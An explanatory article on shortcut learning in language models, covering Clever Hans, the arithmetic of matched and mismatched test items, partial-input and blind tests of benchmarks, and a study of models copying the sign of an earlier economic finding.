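# Shortcut heuristics in language models and the tests that detect them

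## What a shortcut is and how it can hide behind a good score

In machine learning, a shortcut is a simple rule that gives the right answer on much of a dataset because of a regularity in that data, but fails where the regularity is absent. Researchers have found shortcuts in image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that follows a shortcut can score as high on a test as a model with the ability the test is meant to measure, and the difference shows only when the data change.

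Suppose a test asks whether the number of parked cars rises or falls when a town raises its parking fee. The *intended rule*, the method of reaching the answer that the makers want to test, is to work out how drivers respond to a higher price. Suppose also that the prompt (the text the model receives) begins with a *demonstration*, a solved example, in which a higher bus fare in another town led to fewer bus trips. Picking up a task from demonstrations, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training sets), is called *in-context learning*. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training an existing model further on data for a particular task.

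A model can reach "fall" by reasoning through the economics or by copying the *sign* of the demonstration, meaning the direction of the effect. Copying the sign is the shortcut, and the sign in the demonstration is its *cue*, the feature the shortcut relies on. Both routes lead to the right answer here, so the question is a *matched* item. If the town cuts its fee instead, the number of cars should rise but the copied answer is still "fall", so the item is *mismatched*. Researchers have looked for this kind of sign copying in predictions of economic effects.

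### Clever Hans

The best-known example of a shortcut comes from a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans tapping out answers to sums, calendar questions and spelling problems with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner, as he describes in *Clever Hans*.

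When Hans had to read a number from a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he did not. An earlier series with smaller blinders was less clear. In 39 of its 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and 72% of those answers were right. Anyone who counted these tests as "unseen" would have concluded, as several observers did, that the horse needed no visual sign.

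The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners bent forward slightly after posing a problem, and Hans began to tap. At the expected count they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then deliberately gave the cue at the wrong moment. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, and Hans tapped 20. Asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 when Pfungst held still until 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. Earlier tests without the cue had shown that Hans needed it, and these showed that he needed nothing else. At his exhibitions the questioner normally knew the answer, so nearly every problem Hans faced in public was a matched item, one where the cue led to the right answer.

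### The arithmetic of a good score

Let *p* be the share of matched items in a test. Overall accuracy is then

A = p · A_matched + (1 − p) · A_mismatched.

On a test with p = 0.8, model X gets 90% of matched items and 30% of mismatched items right, for a total of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. Model Y gets 78% of each type right, so its total is also 78%.

| | Matched items | Mismatched items | Total at p = 0.8 | Total at p = 0.2 |
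|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 30% | 78% | 42% |
| Model Y | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The total changes with *p* at a rate equal to the gap between the two accuracies. X has a gap of 60 points, so each drop of 0.1 in *p* lowers its total by 6 points. Y has no gap, so its total stays the same. A program that only followed the cue would score *p*, which is 80% here, and would beat both models on the original test.

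Real gaps can be larger than the one in the example and harder to interpret. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A common shortcut is to answer "entails" when the two sentences share most of their words. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a small, early language model, and tested it on HANS, a test set built around this shortcut. It got 99.2% of the entailing pairs right and 12.9% of the others. On ordinary pairs with high word overlap from the same collection as the training data, it got 96.4% of the entailing pairs right and 82.5% of the others.

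So the same model has a gap of 86 points on one set and 14 on the other. Joshi and colleagues point out that the non-entailing pairs in HANS also require grammar that was rare in training, such as the passive. A low score on mismatched items can therefore come from the cue, the difficulty of the items, or both, and we cannot tell which from the identity alone.

### Why an ordinary test misses shortcuts

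Researchers usually split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity in the first also appears in the second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of a shortcut on this fact. It classifies decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new items from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended solution still works.

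Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. No amount of testing on the original layout could have shown whether the network was using location, shape or pixel count. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", so a rule is a shortcut only relative to somebody's purpose.

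### Why learning favours the cue

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and a shortcut can be an easy way to do that. The cue is easy to read off the input, and on every matched item, following it lowers the error as much as following the intended rule. If all the training items are matched, none counts against the cue. With p = 0.8, a fifth of them do, but the model may settle on the cue early in training. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a review of work on fine-tuned models, cites reading-comprehension systems that learned the shortcut within the first few training iterations. Cleaning the data does not help much either, because the examples that teach a shortcut usually have correct labels, as *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) notes, so filters that look for labelling mistakes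 miss them.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how much a feature's *availability* (how easily a network can extract it) affects a network's reliance on it. They generated data with two features and controlled each one's availability and *predictivity* (how often it points to the right label). The core feature was right 90% of the time. The other was right less often, but they amplified it by making its values larger in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the less predictive feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. These were small networks trained on artificial data, so the sizes of the effects probably do not carry over to language models, though the direction may.

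*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that capable models can overcome a shortcut with only a few mismatched training examples. In its account, once a model has fully learned the shortcut, the matched examples produce almost no error and so barely change the model further. Most of the remaining learning then comes from the mismatched examples. If that is right, including a few mismatched examples in training is much better than including none.

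### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defined the idea formally and strictly in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no feature of the input carries information about the answer by itself. With two possible labels, this means that p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a given word. The word "amazing" should not settle whether a film review is favourable, because a competent reader also considers negation and sarcasm. Under this definition, every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious.

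They then model how people spoil such data. Imagine that reviews containing "amazing" are half favourable and half unfavourable, and that whoever collects them discards an unfavourable one with probability *r*. For every ½ favourable there remain (1 − r)/2 unfavourable, so the favourable share becomes

½ ÷ (½ + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

The share is 0.5 when r = 0 and 0.8 when r = 0.75. It corresponds to *p* in the accuracy identity if we count only items that contain the cue.

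Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test for bias with z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share without bias and *n* the number of items with the word. A slight bias of r = 0.1 gives a share of about 0.526. In 100 items that yields z ≈ 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance; in 10,000 items it yields z ≈ 5.3. When they applied the test to SNLI, a large inference dataset, many ordinary words showed a statistically significant bias. A model fine-tuned on SNLI had learned the pattern. Given a single word, it assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the most strongly associated words than for the least. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may treat the same words differently inside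 a sentence.

Some researchers have objected to this standard. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, and an analyst needs to know the subject to tell which correlation to worry about. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing has no natural stopping point. If single words must carry no information, the same argument applies to pairs of words and then to longer combinations, and a dataset balanced for all of them leaves a model nothing to learn. These objections seem right to the extent that the definition identifies possible shortcuts rather than confirmed ones.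 The statistical test is still useful for finding cues that nobody suspected.

### Shortcuts in prompts

Most of this work concerned models fine-tuned for one task. People now mostly use language models through prompts, so a model can pick up a cue from the prompt as well as from training. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), calls a shortcut *instinctive* if it comes from training and *acquired* if it comes from the demonstrations in the prompt.

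| Origin | Name in the survey | What the answer follows |
|---|---|---|
| Instinctive | Vanilla-label bias | A preferred answer word, often a frequent one, whatever the prompt |
| Instinctive | Context-label bias | The format of the prompt or the order of examples and options |
| Instinctive | Domain-label bias | Prior associations with the subject or the task |
| Instinctive | Reasoning-label bias | A surface link to the answer that skips the steps between |
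| Acquired | Lexicon | A word or symbol that accompanies one label in the demonstrations |
| Acquired | Concept | A kind of thing, such as cities, that accompanies one label |
| Acquired | Overlap | Words shared by two parts of the input |
| Acquired | Position | Where the decisive text stood in the demonstrations |
| Acquired | Text style | The manner of writing, such as Shakespearean English |
| Acquired | Group dynamics | The commonest answer among the demonstrations, or the odd one out among the options |

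The boundary between instinctive and acquired shortcuts is loose, and Song and colleagues think that instinctive shortcuts can make acquired ones easier to pick up. Sign copying could belong to either group. The sign comes from a demonstration, which suggests an acquired shortcut, but the same behaviour would result from a general tendency to repeat answers near the end of a prompt, which the survey lists as instinctive.

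The two reviews also differ on the effect of model size. Du and colleagues report that larger fine-tuned models lose less accuracy when the data change. The later survey cites several studies in which larger prompted models relied more on shortcuts. One explanation it offers is that larger models are better at learning new patterns from demonstrations, including misleading ones.

### Neighbouring cases, and a hard one

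A memorised answer is a stored reply to a particular question. Fresh questions from the same source expose memorisation because the model has no stored replies to them, but a shortcut works on those questions too. Some authors count memorisation as a shortcut, but the remedy for memorisation is new items, while the remedy for other shortcuts is items with a different regularity.

Background knowledge holds outside the dataset. A model asked in 2022 who was president of the United States was right to answer Joe Biden, and Schwartz and Stanovsky regard such fallback answers as a central part of understanding language. The knowledge becomes a problem only if the model gives the same answer when the text says the year is 2019. A rule of thumb is likewise useful where the pattern behind it holds and the person using it knows its limits. The same rule is a shortcut on a test whose makers treat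 the correct answers it produces as evidence of some further ability.

The hard case is a cue that is real but inconclusive evidence. Joshi and colleagues separate irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not". A good reader ignores the name but has to use the "not". An earlier study of a similar policy is this second kind of evidence about a new policy. Suppose earlier and new findings have the same sign in 80% of cases, or odds of 4 to 1. If the details of the new case independently favour the opposite sign by 3 to 1, copying the earlier sign is still the better bet, at 4 to 3. If they favour the opposite sign by 10 to 1, it becomes the better bet, at 10 to 4.

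So even an ideal forecaster can do worse on mismatched items, and a gap alone does not show that a model is using a shortcut. The same problem limits a definition that works well for planted hints. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with a hint in the prompt and wrong without it, but removing real evidence can have the same effect on sound reasoning. A better question is whether a model relies on the cue more than the evidence warrants. Hermann and colleagues generated their own data, so they knew how much the statistically optimal classifier relied on the cue and could subtract that from the model's reliance. Nobody has that benchmark for questions about the real world, so researchers have to approach the question indirectly.

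Several kinds of test can detect shortcuts. Withholding part of the question shows whether the rest is enough for a good score. Replacing an earlier finding with an unrelated one of the same sign shows whether the finding's content or its sign drives the prediction. Comparing answers within groups of similar questions reveals a consistent preference for one answer. Putting misleading patterns in a prompt's examples shows whether a model picks up a cue that appears only there, and training a model on data with a planted shortcut shows when it relies on the shortcut instead of the rule. Rewriting questions so that the shortcut and the rule give different answers shows which one the model follows. Measuring internal activity can help when the answers alone don't show whether the model is using a shortcut.

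## Tests that withhold part of the question

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to remove the part of a question that the intended rule depends on and see how well a model does with the rest. Researchers call this a *partial-input test*, or a *blind* test when the missing part is an image. In the parking example, we could delete the words that say whether the town raised or cut its fee. Without them, nobody can work out what happens to the number of cars, so a model that still beats guessing must be using something else in the text.

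### How the test works

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher decides which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a model from scratch on the cut training items, and measures its accuracy on the cut test items.

That accuracy means little until we compare it with chance and with the score from always giving the most common answer. If "fall" is right for 70% of the parking questions, a model can score 70% by always answering "fall". Small differences may also be due to luck. On 1,000 questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so luck could easily explain a score of 26% but is unlikely to explain 30%.

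With recent models, researchers often skip the training and prompt the model with what is left of the question, which can give very different results. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tried both methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. Given the options without the question, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the right one 23% of the time when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning on the options of other questions. Chance is 10%. Prompting measures only what a model can already do with the remaining text, so it can miss shortcuts the model could learn from the dataset. Even the trained score is a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the options alone, since a better model might find more shortcuts.

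### The origin in natural language inference

The test became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. Researchers call the first sentence of each pair the *premise* and the second the *hypothesis*, and they label a pair "neutral" if it shows neither entailment nor contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though the task makes no sense without the premise. The classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later and more varied collection, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

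The cues came from the way people had written the data. Paid online workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For entailment, they made the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a cue for contradiction, probably because many of the photographs the premises described showed dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest cues for entailment.

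Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always giving the most common answer on six of them. This comparison matters because high accuracy alone can mislead. On a dataset about adjectives, the model got 85.27% right, but always giving the most common answer scored exactly the same. On another dataset, generated automatically from linguistic annotations, the model got 86.57%, compared with 65.44% for the most common answer and 80.6% for the best previously published system, which saw both sentences.

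Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" items, which their classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. I think the scores justify only a weaker claim. A model that followed only the classifier's cues would have got almost none of the hard items right. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons, as Joshi and colleagues found with HANS.

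Deleting the easy items may not solve the problem either. If we remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, and a model can learn to associate it with those labels instead.

### Training on the test set

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, extended the method to questions about images and videos. A model may answer such a question blind, without seeing the image or video, because it knows something about the world, such as how tall refrigerators usually are, or because it has learned a regularity in that particular set of questions. An ordinary blind test does not distinguish between these explanations, and it misses regularities that the model has not yet had a chance to learn.

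Their Test-set Stress-Test separates them as follows.

1. Remove the images or videos, and keep the text of the questions and answer options.
2. Split the test set at random into *k* parts, usually five.
3. Fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four of the parts with their correct answers, and score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn as the fifth.

Each question *x* then has a score s(x) from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability the model gives to the right option; for a numerical one, it measures how close the answer comes. The same model without any fine-tuning gives a *zero-shot* score s₀(x). The average gain over all N questions is

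Δ = (1/N) Σ [s(x) − s₀(x)].

If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 both before and after training, it could already answer the question, so the question adds nothing to the sum. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.70, the question adds 0.45, and the model must have learned something useful from the other questions.

Training on test answers is normally cheating, and Brown and colleagues say they chose the phrase to provoke. They intend the procedure as a check for designers to run before releasing a benchmark. They use the test set partly because most benchmarks of this kind have no training data, and partly because a separate sample could miss quirks of the released questions.

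| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, after training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
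| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The gains are large on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose makers generated the questions from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate their size from the category alone. The category helps much less with ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

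MMMU shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training on the other questions does not raise Qwen2-7B's blind score when that score averages probabilities. Brown and colleagues infer that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge the models already have. This seems right, and blind scores on MMMU rise with model size, but the comparison is between two different models. If we instead count how often Qwen2-7B's top choice is right, training raises its blind score by 5.4 points.

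MMStar serves as a control. The untrained model's scores are similarly low on MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench (25.5), so a prompted blind test would not distinguish the two. Training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions. Several VSI-Bench questions can be about the same room, so the model might learn about particular rooms instead of general patterns. Keeping all the questions about a room in the same part of the data split lowers the overall VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

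A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test answers. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions they generated from the same templates but with different rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

### Removing the questions a blind model can answer

Designers can also use the score s(x) to list suspect questions. Brown and colleagues propose removing the highest-scoring batch, rerunning the whole test on the rest, and repeating these steps until a set number of questions are gone or no high scores are left. They rerun the test because each removal can create new patterns, as in the example with "no".

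The released, cleaned version of VSI-Bench was made with filters written by hand for each type of question. One filter, for example, was based on how close an object's size was to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video model's score then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video.

Removing the questions that a blind model finds easy is almost certain to lower the blind score. The gap between the full and blind scores is more informative when compared with the gap after random removals. The hand-written filters widened it from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The automatic procedure, run within each question type at the same removal rate, widened it less, to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, removing 100 suspect questions changed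 another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 1,000 random removals. We would expect this if MMMU has few learnable patterns to remove.

There are reasons not to treat the cleaned set as a replacement for the original. The gap grew substantially only for the two models that started with the highest blind scores; for LLaVA-Video before fine-tuning, it went from 10.8 to 11.0. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but 2% of the easy ones. Which questions are removed also depends heavily on the detector. Brown and colleagues built a second, simpler detector from decision trees, and of the 1,132 questions that at least one detector removed, only 68 were removed by both.

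### Showing only the answer options

In multiple-choice tests, researchers usually withhold the question and show only the options. The Qwen3-4B model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned picked the right option in 39% of items in MMLU, a popular exam benchmark with four options, and in 83% of items in a two-option version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and the filtering was partly meant to stop models from succeeding without the question. Prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

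We cannot tell from these scores how the model chose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question, and with and without reasoning. Given only the options, all the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was missing, and in most of them when it was present. Longer reasoning helped only slightly.

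They then read 180 of the written reasoning traces from ARC, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones, and found five strategies.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Choosing "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Rejecting a food chain in which spiders eat grass |
| Finding patterns among the options | Noticing that three of four resources are non-renewable |
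| Guessing the missing question | Seeing oil, coal, trees and aluminum, and supposing that the question asks for a renewable resource |
| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. This suggests that many correct answers came from reconstructing the question. But a model could also pick an option first and then think of a question to fit it. A question that fits the right option is more likely to resemble the real one, so the 83% figure would be much the same in that case.

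The traces may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked them. Given a trace, GPT-5 could identify the option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. When they altered the options in 42 questions, for example by replacing one with "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence, which seems about right.

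*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses guessed questions to detect shortcuts automatically. Three strong models each see only the options, choose one and guess the question. Another model then judges whether each guess matches the original. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models both choose correctly and guess the question wrongly. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the other things are hard to recycle and the question is probably about recycling. BenchMarker would count only the drink reasoning as a shortcut. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, compared with 64% for a rule that never reports a shortcut.

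The extra condition reduced the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models were on average about as accurate on the reported items as on the others, and removing those items did not change the models' ranking. If the models had relied heavily on these shortcuts in the normal test, we would expect higher accuracy on the reported items, unless those items are also harder in some other way.

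BenchMarker and the fine-tuning tests can give different results for the same dataset. BenchMarker finds shortcuts in 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but Chandak and colleagues find MMLU-Pro far more vulnerable than MMLU. The fine-tuned score was 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. A language model wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to tell apart from the right one. A prompted model may not detect that pattern, so a dataset with a clean BenchMarker result may still contain shortcuts that a model could learn by training on similar data.

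### Whether good guessing is a flaw

Balepur and colleagues argue in both papers that answering correctly without the question is not always a fault. Students with partial knowledge also make informed guesses, and a model that reconstructs the question "which of these is renewable?" and answers "trees" has to know that trees are renewable. Poliak and colleagues had already said in 2018 that a model might legitimately answer from knowledge about the world, but not from statistical quirks of the data.

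By contrast, if a benchmark is supposed to measure vision, Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut any pattern that makes the image unnecessary, wherever it comes from. Real dishwashers do come in standard sizes, but an answer based on this fact doesn't show whether the model can measure an object in a video.

I find the reply convincing for tests of a specific ability but less so for tests of general knowledge. In the parking example with the direction of the fee change deleted, a model might answer "fall" because towns raise fees more often than they cut them. That inference is sensible, but it should not earn credit on a test of economic reasoning. Guessing the answer to the item about trees, however, uses most of the knowledge that the question was meant to test. When an inference rests on a superficial feature of the options, rewriting them can help. One ARC question asked what would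 best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the others belonged in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer without the question.

### What a low score leaves open

A partial-input test can also miss shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI. The code word A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, A with D meant neutral, and so on, so that each code word appeared equally often with every label. Neither code word alone reveals the label, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding the rest of the text.

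Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding only the last noun of the premise, a seemingly useless word, raised accuracy to 74.6% and cut errors by about 15%. A score near chance therefore rules out only the patterns that the tested model could find in the part of the input it was given.

### Whether models use the shortcut when they see everything

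The most important limit is that a high score from a model that sees only hypotheses doesn't show that a model given the premises too would ignore them. The first model can use only the cues in the hypotheses, but a model that also sees the premise may use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person who learns a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. The person has to cheat if we hide the relevant information, but may learn the task properly if they can see all of it.

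They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model of the same generation as BERT. Fine-tuned on SNLI, it got 70% with only the hypothesis and 91% with both sentences. They took items that a simple classifier could solve from cues and rewrote only the premise, so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get nearly all of these wrong. The model given both sentences got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. Accuracy on a related task was about 75%. So the model clearly used the premise, though the drop from 91% suggests it may also have relied on the cues to some extent.

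Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got more mixed results from a test that requires no rewriting. They replaced the premise with one from a random other item, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often models changed an earlier answer of "entails" or "contradicts". Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept an answer that the new premise could not support. For reading comprehension, the rate was above 95%, even though models that saw only part of the input beat the simplest baseline by 32 to 71 points. Strong partial-input scores were therefore a poor guide to how models behaved when given the full input. However, a model that merely checks for shared words would also pass this test.

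*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. To test whether a judge uses a cue, the paper moves the cue within the record of the agent's work and leaves the error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue.

Elazar and colleagues also ran their test on prompted models. With no demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the MultiNLI items after the premise changed. With nine demonstrations, it changed its answer on only 62%, even though its accuracy on ordinary items rose.

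## Copying the sign of an earlier finding when predicting economic effects

Adding demonstrations made GPT-3 rely less on the premise, and the sign of a demonstration's answer can also act as a cue. *EconCausal* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested for sign copying in economics by giving models the result of one published study and asking them to predict the sign that another study reported for a similar effect in a different setting. The 2026 revision covers 19 models and includes several controls.

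### The findings

Each finding in the dataset has a treatment, an outcome, the sign of the effect and a description of the setting, up to 100 words long. The sign can be positive, negative, "none" (no statistically significant effect) or "mixed" (the effect differs between groups or between versions of the analysis). In one finding, the treatment is an increase in government spending, the outcome is national output, the setting is the United States between 1955 and 2014, and the sign is positive.

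Lee and colleagues started with 5,006 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini listed each paper's causal claims three times, and the researchers kept claims that appeared in at least two of the lists. Three other models then scored every claim on six criteria, such as whether its sign matched the paper's main estimate. This filter removed 27.3% of the claims, leaving 10,490 from 2,595 papers.

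Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 206 of the claims. They approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter. The sign was rarely the problem, scoring at least 2 out of 3 on 97.6% of the claims they checked.

### The pairs

The test needs pairs of findings about nearly the same effect in different settings. Lee and colleagues built them in three steps.

1. They looked for papers that shared a subject code, such as the one for wage levels, and of which one cited the other. This gave 67,128 candidate pairs of findings.
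2. They measured how similar the treatments and the outcomes were in wording and kept the top 10%, or 6,712 pairs.
3. They asked another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whether the treatments, the outcomes and the relationship between them were comparable. They told it to disregard differences in country, period and institutions, because those are the differences that might change the sign.

In the third step, the effect of a cut in employers' payroll tax on employment would pair well with the effect of a cut in employers' social security contributions on hiring. Daily wages and hours worked are related outcomes, but they would not count as comparable. The procedure left 415 pairs. In each pair, the model sees one finding with its sign (the example) and has to predict the sign of the other (the target). The example can come from either the citing or the cited study, so it is not always the older one.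 Some targets appear in more than one pair, so there are only 273 different targets.

In a small human check of the pairs, three economists judged ten candidates, and their majority view agreed with the model's decision on eight. Lee and colleagues also tried two stricter levels of matching, which left 170 and 17 pairs. If loose matching explained the errors on mismatched pairs, stricter matching should have raised accuracy on those pairs. For the 12 closed models (whose weights the companies keep private), accuracy instead fell from 50.7% to 46.4% and then 41.7%, although 17 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

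### What copying alone would score

The example and the target have the same sign in 291 of the 415 pairs. A program that only copied the example's sign would therefore score 70.12%.

The 19 models average 74.75%, less than five points more. Five of them, including GPT-4o, score lower than the copying program. The average hides a large difference between the 291 matched pairs, where the models get 87.74% right, and the 124 mismatched pairs, where they get 44.27% right. The accuracy identity puts the two together:

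0.7012 × 87.74 + 0.2988 × 44.27 = 61.52 + 13.23 = 74.75.

The models might do worse on the mismatched pairs for reasons unrelated to the example, so the 43-point gap doesn't by itself show copying. A target whose sign differs from that of a closely related study is more likely to be an unusual result, and unusual results are hard to predict. Some signs are also harder to predict than others. Across all 415 pairs, the models correctly predicted 83% of the positive effects and 73% of the negative ones, but only 49% of the mixed ones and 24% of those labelled "none". Whether a study reports a significant effect depends partly on its sample size, so a model could get the economics right and still miss a "none".

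### Removing the example, or replacing it

Lee and colleagues asked about the same targets with no example in the prompt, to measure how hard the targets are on their own. They also tried a *placebo example*, an unrelated finding with the same form and sign as the real example. In the earlier parking case, a placebo for the bus fare study might be a study in which a vaccine reduced hospital visits, which is also a negative effect.

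| Prompt | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs | Gap | All 415 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 83.32% | 55.81% | 27.51 | 75.10% |
| Placebo example | 79.42% | 51.83% | 27.59 | 71.18% |
| Related example | 87.74% | 44.27% | 43.47 | 74.75% |

(The totals for the first two rows follow from the accuracy identity.)

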